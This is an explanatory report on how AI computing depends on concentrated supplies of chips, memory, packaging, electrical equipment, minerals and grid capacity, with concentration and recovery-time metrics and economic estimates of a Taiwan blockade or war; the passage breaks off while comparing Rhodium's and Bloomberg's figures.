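# How AI Depends on Concentrated Supplies of Chips, Electrical Equipment, Minerals and Grid Capacity

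## What an AI data centre needs, and when a shortage becomes a vulnerability

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of specialised computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Its supply chain includes the factories that make the computers, the equipment that brings electricity to them, the power plants, and the refineries and mines that supply all of these. At several points, the chain depends on a handful of companies or on factories in a single country. Here, "transformer" always means the electrical device that raises or lowers the voltage of alternating current, not the neural-network design of the same name.

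### From the servers back to the mines

An AI data centre campus that draws one gigawatt uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its server racks are far denser than ordinary ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a rack the size of a large refrigerator that can weigh more than a pick-up truck and, by 2027, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

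The servers hold AI accelerators, processors that do the bulk arithmetic of AI quickly. Each accelerator combines several chips in one unit. A leading-edge logic chip, a processor made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the two closely together. Companies such as Nvidia design the logic chip and pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to produce it. Most of that production happens in Taiwan. A shortage of either memory or packaging can delay an accelerator even when its logic chip is ready. The IEA expects the current HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

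Power electronics convert the building's electricity supply to the form and voltage that chips can use. This equipment now includes batteries, because the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

The campus has a substation at its edge. Its transformers lower the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level the site can distribute, and its switchgear isolates faults and routes power. The transformers have cores of grain-oriented electrical steel, which few mills make. The site also needs a grid connection, meaning the studies, approval and equipment that let it draw power from the public grid.

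The substation's electricity comes from a power plant, either on the campus or far away. If the plant is far away, another transformer raises the voltage for transmission. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, separates grid power, on-site projects and off-grid "bridge" power because each uses different equipment. On-site generation usually means gas turbines, engines that burn gas to spin a generator. By the IEA's analysis, on-site gas capacity has to exceed demand by 30 to 70% to be reliable, so the one-gigawatt campus would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of plant. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* explains that only a limited number of metal-casting works can produce the superalloys, coatings and single-crystal blades for the hottest parts of an advanced turbine.

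The supply chain goes back to the mines and the refineries that turn ore into usable metal. The IEA lists copper, aluminium, silicon, gallium, rare earth elements and battery minerals among the materials that data centres need in sizeable amounts. Many of these are also used in energy equipment. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* gives copper as the main example, since data centres, power lines and electric vehicles all use it, and reports an IEA estimate that supply could fall 30% short of demand by 2035.

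### The scale of demand

All the world's data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, a little under 2% of that. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts 2025 growth in electricity demand at 17% for data centres overall and 50% for AI-focused sites, compared with 3% for global electricity demand.

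In its main 2026 report on AI, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, raised the figure slightly, to approximately 1,000 terawatt-hours, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The higher figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), so it depends on what governments have said they will do.

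The increase, about 515 terawatt-hours, equals the annual consumption of about 59 one-gigawatt campuses running continuously at full power. Developers have already proposed most of that capacity. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same *Outlook*, fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand, though not all of them will go ahead. The projection is also a poor guide to how much computing capacity companies want, because it already reflects limits on supply. The IEA says that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment.

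### Bottlenecks and vulnerabilities

A bottleneck exists where demand outruns supply, whether or not anyone intends it. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, faster than factories could expand, so the queue lengthened. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* describes the same problem across the electrical industry, with some suppliers' switchgear effectively sold out through 2028. However, buyers who fear a long wait place orders with several manufacturers at once, and analysts told The Next Web that this double-ordering may inflate the backlog.

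A geopolitical vulnerability exists where a state, a war or an accident can cut off a supply and others cannot replace it in time, even if there is no shortage beforehand. A mineral can be cheap and plentiful for decades while one country refines nearly all of it, and buyers will not see the risk in its price.

The distinction between a bottleneck and a vulnerability matters because their remedies can conflict. The quickest way to relieve a bottleneck is often to expand where the skilled workers and suppliers already are, but a second factory next door to the first is exposed to the same blockade or earthquake. Moving production elsewhere reduces the vulnerability but usually costs more and takes longer, so the bottleneck persists in the meantime. Bottlenecks also make vulnerabilities worse, because when every factory in an industry is running at capacity, those still operating after a supply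 cut can't replace the lost output.

### Power over a hub

Political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, offer a theory of how this kind of vulnerability turns into power. In their account, a few "hubs" come to handle most of an economic network's traffic over time because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, costs fall with scale, and firms at the centre learn more than those at the edge. Businesses build hubs because they are efficient, and governments later discover that a hub on their territory gives them power over everyone who depends on it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

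The advantage lets a state use the hub to see what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and institutions that let it use the hub in that way.

Farrell and Newman compare two networks, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, served some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could both read its traffic and expel a country's banks from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information from the large American companies at the centre, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another state. The size of its market or army does not easily explain why the same country had different powers over the two networks.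 Two cases do not establish a general law, and the article presents them only as a test of plausibility.

An older school of thought expects such power to fade. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman take as their main opponents, argued that global networks have several possible hubs, that dependence tends to run both ways, and that gaps in a network fill in over time. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, but grant that networks may change in the longer run. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast networks change, which for AI depends on how many years a rival foundry or refinery would take to develop.

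The theory fits some links better than others. It fits leading-edge foundries well, since many chip designers order from very few plants. It fits copper poorly, since Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Refined minerals that come mostly from China fall somewhere between. They may not need a network theory, because a buyer who relies on one country and has no substitute is in the ordinary two-sided dependence that scholars described decades earlier. The theory also does not cover accidents, which can be just as abrupt. Farrell and Newman recount that in 2008 a dragging anchor cut two undersea cables near the Egyptian coast, and large parts of South Asia and the Middle East lost internet access.

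### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how few suppliers a market has is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of all market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. The American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

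Suppose five companies each sell 20% of some component. The index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If four of them have their factories in one country and the fifth has its factories in another, the shares by country are 80% and 20%, and the index is 80² + 20² = 6,800. An antitrust lawyer worried about prices would use the company figure, but the country figure is the one to use for assessing the risk from a blockade or an export control (a rule that bans certain exports or requires a government licence for them).

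Even the country figure doesn't measure stocks, substitutes, or how quickly someone else could start production. If a single country made all of a part that any competent workshop could copy within a month, the score would be 10,000 but the danger would be slight.

### Time to survive and time to recover

Two measures from industrial engineering provide what the index lacks. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a supplier to one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to idle worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2015) describes the method that Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues then developed with Ford. They asked what would happen if a given supplier stopped for any reason, rather than guessing the probability of floods, strikes or fires.

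*Time to recover* is the time a supplier or factory takes to return to full function after a disruption. For a whole industry, it makes sense to widen this to include the time needed to replace the lost supply. *Time to survive* is the longest the system can keep going after the disruption without any loss of performance. It depends on stocks and alternative sources.

The model removes one site at a time for as long as it would take to recover. It then calculates Ford's best response, such as moving stock, switching suppliers or idling the least important plants, and records the remaining loss. Of the 4,534 sites, 2,773 would have caused no loss if disrupted and 408 a very large one. Some of the largest losses would have come from disruptions at suppliers of cheap parts, to which Ford's managers had paid little attention. The same could happen in AI, where most of the money and attention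 goes to accelerators.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues introduced time to survive partly because suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover. Subtracting one time from the other gives the period in which users actually go short:

exposed period = time to recover − time to survive, or zero if the result is negative

*Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain* builds on the same pair of measures and calls its key metric "risk exposure time". Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports that Simchi-Levi, who now works there, used this approach in February 2020 to predict that Covid-19 would force plants in the United States and Europe to slow or shut in mid-March, as many did.

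In a hypothetical case, builders of AI data centres install 1,000 units of a power component each month. Country A makes 700 and other countries make 300. When Country A halts exports, the other producers raise their output to 400 by adding shifts, which leaves a gap of 600 a month. Warehouses hold 1,800 units, so the time to survive is 1,800 ÷ 600 = 3 months. A replacement factory takes 15 months to build, so the exposed period is 15 − 3 = 12 months, and builders go without 12 × 600 = 7,200 units. If each campus needs 600 units, the shortage delays twelve campuses.

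Doubling the stockpile would cut the exposed period to nine months. If the other producers had no spare capacity, the gap would be 700 a month and the stock would last about eleven weeks. If Country A ended the cut after two months, the exposed period would be zero. Simchi-Levi and colleagues observe that the effect of a disruption often depends on its duration and not on its cause. That is true, but the duration of a deliberate cut is a political decision, since a government can lift a ban in a day, while a bombed factory takes longer to rebuild.

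Real recovery times are hard to estimate. A first guess is the lead time, the wait between an order and its delivery, because a buyer who loses a supplier joins the back of another supplier's queue. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, gives the International Energy Agency's figures as one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. These are the waits when every factory is working. They would grow after a large cut in supply, because all the lost supplier's customers would turn to the same few alternatives at once.

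The effect of a supply cut also depends on whether it disrupts the building of data centres or their operation. Accelerators and transformers already installed keep working when deliveries of new ones stop, so the loss is capacity that never gets built. But if a campus runs on its own gas turbines and its fuel supply stops, it can operate only as long as its stored fuel, batteries and any backup connection can power it.

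## Why the most advanced AI chips come from East Asia

An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's Blackwell is designed in California and may be installed in Texas, but most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, estimates that the foundry makes the logic chips about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships. Packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping, and the memory has to arrive by then.

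### Design

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the four largest designers of AI chips, and all are American. Design needs engineers and software but no factory, so it is the stage least tied to East Asia. But it does tie the designer to a foundry, because engineers lay out a chip for one company's manufacturing process. Moving to another foundry means redoing much of the layout and proving it again on test chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, chairman of the world's largest foundry, told analysts that it takes about five years to get from learning a process to volume production. Wei has an obvious interest in customers believing this. Some customers do use more than one foundry. Tesla, for example, has placed chip programmes with both TSMC and Samsung.

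Foundries label their processes in nanometres (TSMC's include N4, N3 and N2), but the labels mark generations, not the size of any particular feature. Until recently, the main AI accelerators used a mixture of generations. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), the main accelerators are all moving to TSMC's N3 in 2026, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. Many of the processors and network chips around them also use N3.

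### Lithography machines, wafers and chemicals

A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print patterns onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company that sells EUV machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with it only in older types of machine. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin to produce the light, then guides it with mirrors through a vacuum, because air and glass would absorb it. ASML spent about two decades making this work, with specialised suppliers such as the German optics firm Zeiss. Only a handful of chipmakers buy the machines, so a second entrant would have little chance of earning back the same investment.

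One of the hardest links to replace is therefore in Europe, but it does not seem to be holding back production at the moment. TSMC's finance chief said in July that the company saw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it arranges its tools with suppliers well in advance. ASML's newest generation, High-NA EUV, prints finer features but covers only half as much area in each exposure. The Chinese business reporter 郑 (2026) writes in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC plans to start using it in 2030.

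The wafers and chemicals come largely from Japan. By long-standing industry estimates, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco supply roughly half of the world's silicon wafers, and Japanese companies supply around nine-tenths of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the circuit pattern is formed. Plants for these materials cost far less than a fab, but it is hard to make the materials pure enough. A trace of the wrong metal in a cheap chemical can ruin wafers worth many times more, so fabs test a new supplier's material for months and are reluctant to switch afterwards. In the study described above, Ford's managers overlooked similarly cheap parts.

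### Fabrication

Inside the fab, a wafer goes through hundreds of steps as machines repeatedly deposit material, expose a pattern and etch it. Workers then cut the wafer into individual chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and the difficulty of achieving a high yield is a main reason so few companies make accelerators.

The simplest model of yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Take a defect density of 0.1. A phone processor of 1 cm² has a yield of 90%, but a large AI die of 8 cm² has a yield of only 45%. If engineers halve the defect density, the phone chip's yield rises to 95% and the AI chip's to 67%. The same improvement gives the phone maker about 5% more chips and the accelerator maker about half as many again. Designers soften the loss by switching off faulty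 sections of a die and selling the rest, so real figures are better than this, but a foundry with slightly dirtier lines is still at a much bigger disadvantage in AI chips than in phone chips.

Engineers find and remove defects by running wafers in volume, so the foundry with the most orders learns fastest. In Farrell and Newman's theory, such learning is one of the ways hubs reinforce themselves. Spending also reinforces the lead. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. That is about five times the 2025 foundry sales of Samsung, its closest rival, which were $12.63 billion according to figures from the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan. Wei says that for the coming A14 generation, it takes five to seven years to develop the process, build the capacity and reach high volume.

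Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 75%, Samsung's at 6.4% and that of SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, at 5%. These shares produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,700, more than three times the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had products with 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, so neither rival is years behind in technology. But Samsung's foundry share has slipped since then, and Counterpoint sees better yields on Samsung's 2-nanometre process as the key to winning orders. Liao (2026), in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, similarly argues that Intel's problem is execution and that Japan's state-backed newcomer Rapidus has no record of large-scale production. Liao works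 at a Taiwanese research institute and writes partly as an advocate for the island's industry, but market shares so far support the argument.

None of this means the fabs have to be in Taiwan. TSMC's first fab in Arizona reached volume production in late 2024 with yields comparable to those at home, according to the City of Phoenix, which suggests that the company can take its expertise abroad. Taiwan's remaining advantages are cost, speed and a cluster of nearby suppliers. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. It is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and 郑 reports that five or six are planned elsewhere.

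### How much of the world's advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan?

Officials and journalists quote figures from 62% to 97% for Taiwan's or TSMC's share. Most of these figures are compatible, because they measure different things in different years. Bloomberg Economics uses two, one for Taiwan's factories and one for TSMC's revenue. Zeng, an analyst at the research firm IDC, defines the industry more broadly and gets a much lower share for TSMC (Zeng 2026). The often-repeated 92% comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body.

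| Figure | What it measures | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
| 92% | Taiwan's share of capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres | 2019 | Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association |
| about 90% | TSMC's share of advanced-node fabrication | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 69.9% | TSMC's share of foundry revenue | 2025 | Focus Taiwan |
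| 75% | TSMC's share of foundry revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| 44% | TSMC's share of revenue in "Foundry 2.0" | 2026 forecast | Zeng |

The first two figures measure factory capacity in Taiwan. Taiwan's share fell between 2019 and 2024 mainly because companies elsewhere, above all Samsung in South Korea, added production lines. The 92% figure is from 2019 and is now out of date.

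Bloomberg's other figure, 70%, is TSMC's share of foundry revenue. It matches the 2025 number in the table, and the share has risen since. The share is a poor measure of dependence on Taiwan because it includes old and simple chips and the output of TSMC's plants abroad, but excludes the island's other foundries. It also excludes most of what Intel makes, because Intel mainly produces chips it designs itself. "Foundry 2.0" counts such companies, along with packaging and testing firms, so TSMC's share is smaller by that measure.

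Officials who cite the 97% figure generally apply it to "high-end" or "advanced" chips without saying which ones. No capacity count in the table is close to it. The figure could be about right for AI accelerators alone, but nobody has published a count that would confirm or refute it.

For AI, 62% is probably too low. It is a share of capacity, so a Samsung line with poor yields and few orders counts as much as a fully used TSMC line, and all the main accelerator families use TSMC's processes. Epoch AI's figure of about 90% is closer to the dependence accelerator designers face, although it is TSMC's share and so includes the company's output in Arizona.

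### High-bandwidth memory

Each HBM stack consists of memory dies joined by vertical wires. The dies are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones.

Only three companies make HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States, which makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. In late 2025 TrendForce put SK Hynix at over half of the market and the other two at roughly a quarter each, as Notebookcheck reported. Those shares changed during 2026. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) found that Samsung passed validation first for HBM4, the newest generation, and began shipping in the second quarter. A problem with synchronising the interface delayed SK Hynix's mass production to the third quarter.

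Stacking makes high yields even harder to achieve. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of going on correctly, about 89% of stacks work (0.99¹²). At 95% per layer, only about 54% do. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each pin. Chiam and colleagues say all three makers find this difficult at acceptable yields, Micron most of all. A newcomer would need a competitive DRAM business, then the ability to stack the chips, and then a chip designer willing to qualify its memory.

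HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and close to four times with HBM4. Shifting wafers to HBM therefore removes far more bits of ordinary memory than it adds of HBM. Accelerators also need more HBM with every generation. For example, Nvidia's Rubin carries 50% more than the original Blackwell. As a result, ordinary memory is becoming more expensive. According to S&P Global (2026), analysts expected SK Hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise 265% in 2026.

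That rise has weakened the incentive to make HBM. Chiam and colleagues found in March that profit margins on ordinary memory had matched, and in some cases passed, those on HBM. Buyers had fixed HBM prices in earlier contracts, and Chiam and colleagues predicted that accelerator companies would have to pay more for additional supply in the next round. By June, SK Hynix was moving some of its planned HBM4 capacity to ordinary memory while it dealt with its delay.

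SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all its 2026 output. Samsung has said the same of the HBM capacity it prepared, and Digital Today reports that the company expects supply constraints to continue through 2027. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron Max Out DRAM and HBM Orders* (2026), a blog post by the hosting company Hostzealot, says that all three makers have also sold out for 2027, on three- to five-year contracts partly paid in advance. This is weaker evidence because the post relies on a trade newspaper quoting unnamed industry figures, but it fits the IEA's forecast for HBM. Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments in 2027. Memory makers can't expand much faster than that because they have run short of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space they need, and must build more before they can install new machines.

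### Advanced packaging

Ordinary packaging only puts a die in a protective case with electrical contacts. In TSMC's version of advanced packaging, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring between them. They then mount the assembly on a base that connects it to the circuit board. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it can waste both good processors and good memory.

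TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. TrendForce estimates its CoWoS capacity in 2026 at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside packaging firms. That gives TSMC about 70% of the total. The outside firms include ASE of Taiwan, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. Intel offers an alternative, EMIB, which links dies through small silicon bridges. Google and Amazon have begun to adopt it for some of their chips.

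Packaging has grown faster than any other stage, partly because a packaging line needs less capital than a leading-edge fab. TSMC had capacity for 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. It plans to increase capacity by more than 60% by 2027. Much of the growth is in Taiwan. Two packaging plants are in mass production at Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, and TSMC will build three more there, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

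### Why a wafer from Arizona still flies to Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona site makes logic dies but has no packaging plant to join them to memory. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that the first American-made chips for Nvidia's GB300 came off the line in July 2026 and went to Taiwan for packaging.

This still appears to be the case in December. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), published on 5 December, describes TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona as being in early construction, and TSMC has given no date for particular lines. In Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026), an executive says the plant should open by 2029. TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June to expand packaging in the state, which could allow some products to be packaged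 there sooner.

The detour is technically avoidable. Nvidia has used Amkor to package some of its older H200 accelerators, and Intel can package chips in the United States. A designer could send Arizona wafers to either company after adapting the product and qualifying the new packaging line. But it would have to compete for scarce capacity there too, and the HBM would still have to be shipped across the Pacific from Korea.

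A less familiar problem is that the newest accelerators need a more advanced process than Arizona yet offers. TSMC's only working fab in Arizona makes N4 chips, which suits Blackwell, but Rubin and its competitors use N3, which TSMC aims to produce there from the second half of 2027. Until then, the logic dies for the newest accelerators can't come from Arizona, wherever the packaging is done. TSMC completed the structure of the N3 fab in 2025, but installing the machines, getting the line to produce good chips consistently and qualifying customers' designs take about two more years.

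### Server assembly

The finished accelerators go to contract manufacturers, which mount them on boards and build the racks with power supplies, cooling and network cables. The largest of these manufacturers, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese. Foxconn has put its own share of AI servers at around 40%. Their factories are more widely spread than the chip plants, with sites in Taiwan, mainland China, Mexico and the United States.

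Assembly became a Taiwanese speciality because these companies had already built the world's laptops and servers for decades, close to the suppliers of boards and connectors. A new assembly site doesn't have to improve its yield gradually as a fab does, and a company can set one up much faster. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) therefore describes an AI supply chain that now starts and ends in the United States, although the packaging in between is still done in Taiwan.

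### Wafers, memory or packaging?

In 2025, memory and packaging limited how many accelerators companies could build. Epoch AI calculated that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but there were few other buyers to outbid for HBM or CoWoS.

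By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered N3 wafers the main constraint, followed by memory, while packaging was becoming less of a limit. They estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. This doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's analysis, which counted dies from several process generations, from 3 to 5 nanometres. Chiam and colleagues looked only at N3, which the new accelerators were all moving to at the same time. TSMC can't just start more wafers because, like the memory makers, it is short of cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two more years.

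In July, Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. He also said that the gap between supply and demand for wafers was "very big". Both statements could be true because, according to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match the wafers it expects to have, since spare packaging lines would be a waste. If TSMC added only packaging capacity, it would soon run short of wafers to package.

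The size of the shortage is uncertain. A foundry that raises its prices gains from talk of scarcity, and customers exaggerate what they need. Wei joked that every customer tells the truth, but that the truths don't add up to the truth. TSMC says it checks data centres' progress to make sure its chips won't end up in a warehouse. However, Counterpoint reports that TSMC's N3 capacity was fully used in the third quarter of 2026, and Wei said in October that the gap remained large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow.

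N3 wafers are the most likely limit on production of the newest accelerators in late 2026. HBM is a close second and would probably become the main limit if more wafers were available. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, those wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, provided that memory and packaging were available.

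Weak phone and laptop sales would also free memory, but less usefully. By the same paper's figures, a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, counted in bits. But HBM needs about three times the wafer capacity per bit, so those wafers would yield only about a quarter of the year's HBM demand, and only if manufacturers had the equipment to stack it. In the paper's forecast, shipments fall by 10 to 15%, too little to change the market much.

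The severe packaging shortage will probably ease first. TrendForce expects it to start easing by 2027, as the new lines open and customers take orders elsewhere. Smaller shortages could still delay deliveries. Wei also mentioned a lack of chip-testing machines and of the simple power-management chips that servers use in large numbers.

The move to N3 also makes AI more vulnerable to the loss of a fab. When AI used only a small share of advanced wafers, accelerator companies could have replaced the lost output by buying capacity from phone makers. If AI takes 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, little other capacity will be left to buy, and any loss of N3 production will fall almost entirely on AI.

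## What a blockade or war over Taiwan would do to the supply of computing power

A conflict over Taiwan could stop most of the world's N3 production at once. China claims the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The damage to AI would depend on how far China went, how long the crisis lasted and whether the fabs survived.

### Quarantine, blockade or war

The mildest scenario is a customs quarantine, in which China's coast guard takes control of shipping to the island without sealing it off. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, judges this more feasible for China than a blockade or an invasion, and more likely in the near term. In its scenario, China begins by announcing "enhanced customs inspection rules" that require every cargo ship and tanker to file a declaration with the Chinese authorities. *Taiwan*, by Continuum Economics,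 suggests the coast guard may already be testing the approach with radio requests to ships, but would call it a full quarantine only once China added inspections, boardings, searches and seizures.

Taiwan could keep exporting accelerators during a quarantine, because they are small and valuable enough to go by air and CSIS's scenarios cover only ships. But Taiwan's fuel and many of the fabs' bulk supplies come by sea, so China could slow chip production by delaying a few cargoes, without blocking chip exports.

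In a blockade, the Chinese navy and air force would try to stop most or all ships and aircraft. The fabs would soon run short of electricity, even if nobody attacked them. CSIS's *Lights Out?* draws on 26 wargames of a blockade. In most cases, Taiwan News reports, the island's natural gas would run out within ten days, and its oil and coal would last 7 to 20 weeks without resupply. With no imports, electricity production would fall to 20% in the ninth week, which a speaker at CSIS's *Report Launch* described as only enough for emergency services. The government could give fabs priority for a while, but it could hardly do so once they were competing with hospitals for power. China would also be taking a large risk, because players in the wargames found the pressure to escalate difficult to contain.

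An invasion would probably begin with missile strikes, and many of Taiwan's military targets are near its economic hubs. Bloomberg Economics warns that damage to fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims precisely. Undamaged fabs could still lose power and data links, and their engineers might not want to work under siege.

Bloomberg's analysts consider both a total blockade and an invasion unlikely for now, and expect tensions to keep rising without a major crisis. In *The Taiwan scenarios 1*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute likewise thinks that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would prefer to wear Taiwan down by pressure short of war. American and Taiwanese experts surveyed in 2023 for CSIS's China Power Project thought a violent blockade slightly more likely than an invasion within five years, according to *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. These are educated guesses about operations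 that China has never attempted.

### What Bloomberg's model includes

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce global economic output (GDP) by about $10.6 trillion in its first year. It estimated that a blockade would reduce output by a little over half as much.

| Change in GDP after one year | War | Blockade | Heightened tensions |
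|---|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% | −0.2% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% | −0.6% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% | −0.2% |
| Taiwan | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% | not given |

The losses come from a chip shortage, lost trade and a financial shock. The economists base the chip shortage on factory capacity. Without Taiwan, the world loses 62% of its capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. They treat chips as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops, so they assume that output in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply. In their blockade scenario, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics drops by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. In their war scenario, China also withholds its own exports of older types of chip and shipping breaks down, so the losses outside China rise to 75% and 65%. The economists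 then use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how the losses spread, for example from carmakers to metal producers.

To estimate the trade losses, the economists assume that a war ends all trade between the United States and China, that American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and that ports across East Asia lose capacity. For a blockade, they assume tariffs of 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and American allies. The tariffs stand in for sanctions and export bans, which are harder to model. For each industry, the economists count only the larger of the chip loss and the trade loss, because a car factory that has already stopped for lack of chips loses no further output when it also loses buyers.

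The financial channel is a jump in the VIX, an index of how much traders expect American share prices to swing. The VIX rises by five standard deviations in a war, about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by two in a blockade.

The golden-screw assumption is crude, but it has some precedent. In 2021, a shortage of cheap chips cut European car production by around 13% and German production by nearly 20%, according to Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*. Manufacturers would lose less than the assumption implies if they had stocks or could put scarce chips in their most profitable products, and more if they couldn't do without a particular Taiwanese chip. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost over 15% of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely.

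AI is one of the industries that would lose more. TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators, so output of these chips would fall by closer to 90% than 60%.

Bloomberg's estimate that a year-long blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by 12.5% also looks much too small. CSIS's electricity figures imply that most industry would shut down within about two months, and an economy in that condition for the rest of the year would shrink by far more. A larger figure for Taiwan would hardly change the world total, since Taiwan accounts for less than 1% of world GDP.

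More importantly, the model leaves out China's exports of critical minerals and magnets, which China would probably ban at once. It may also understate a market crash, because American share prices and investment now depend heavily on optimism about AI. Its war scenario stays within the Asia-Pacific, with no strikes on the American or Chinese homeland and no nuclear weapons. On the other hand, the model may overstate the losses by assuming that either crisis lasts a year. Bloomberg's own analysts think a war might last a few months and that a blockade would end much sooner than a year.

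### Why Rhodium's figure is so much lower

A 2022 study by Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. Bloomberg's 5.3% for a blockade comes to nearly $6 trillion, but the two figures measure different things.

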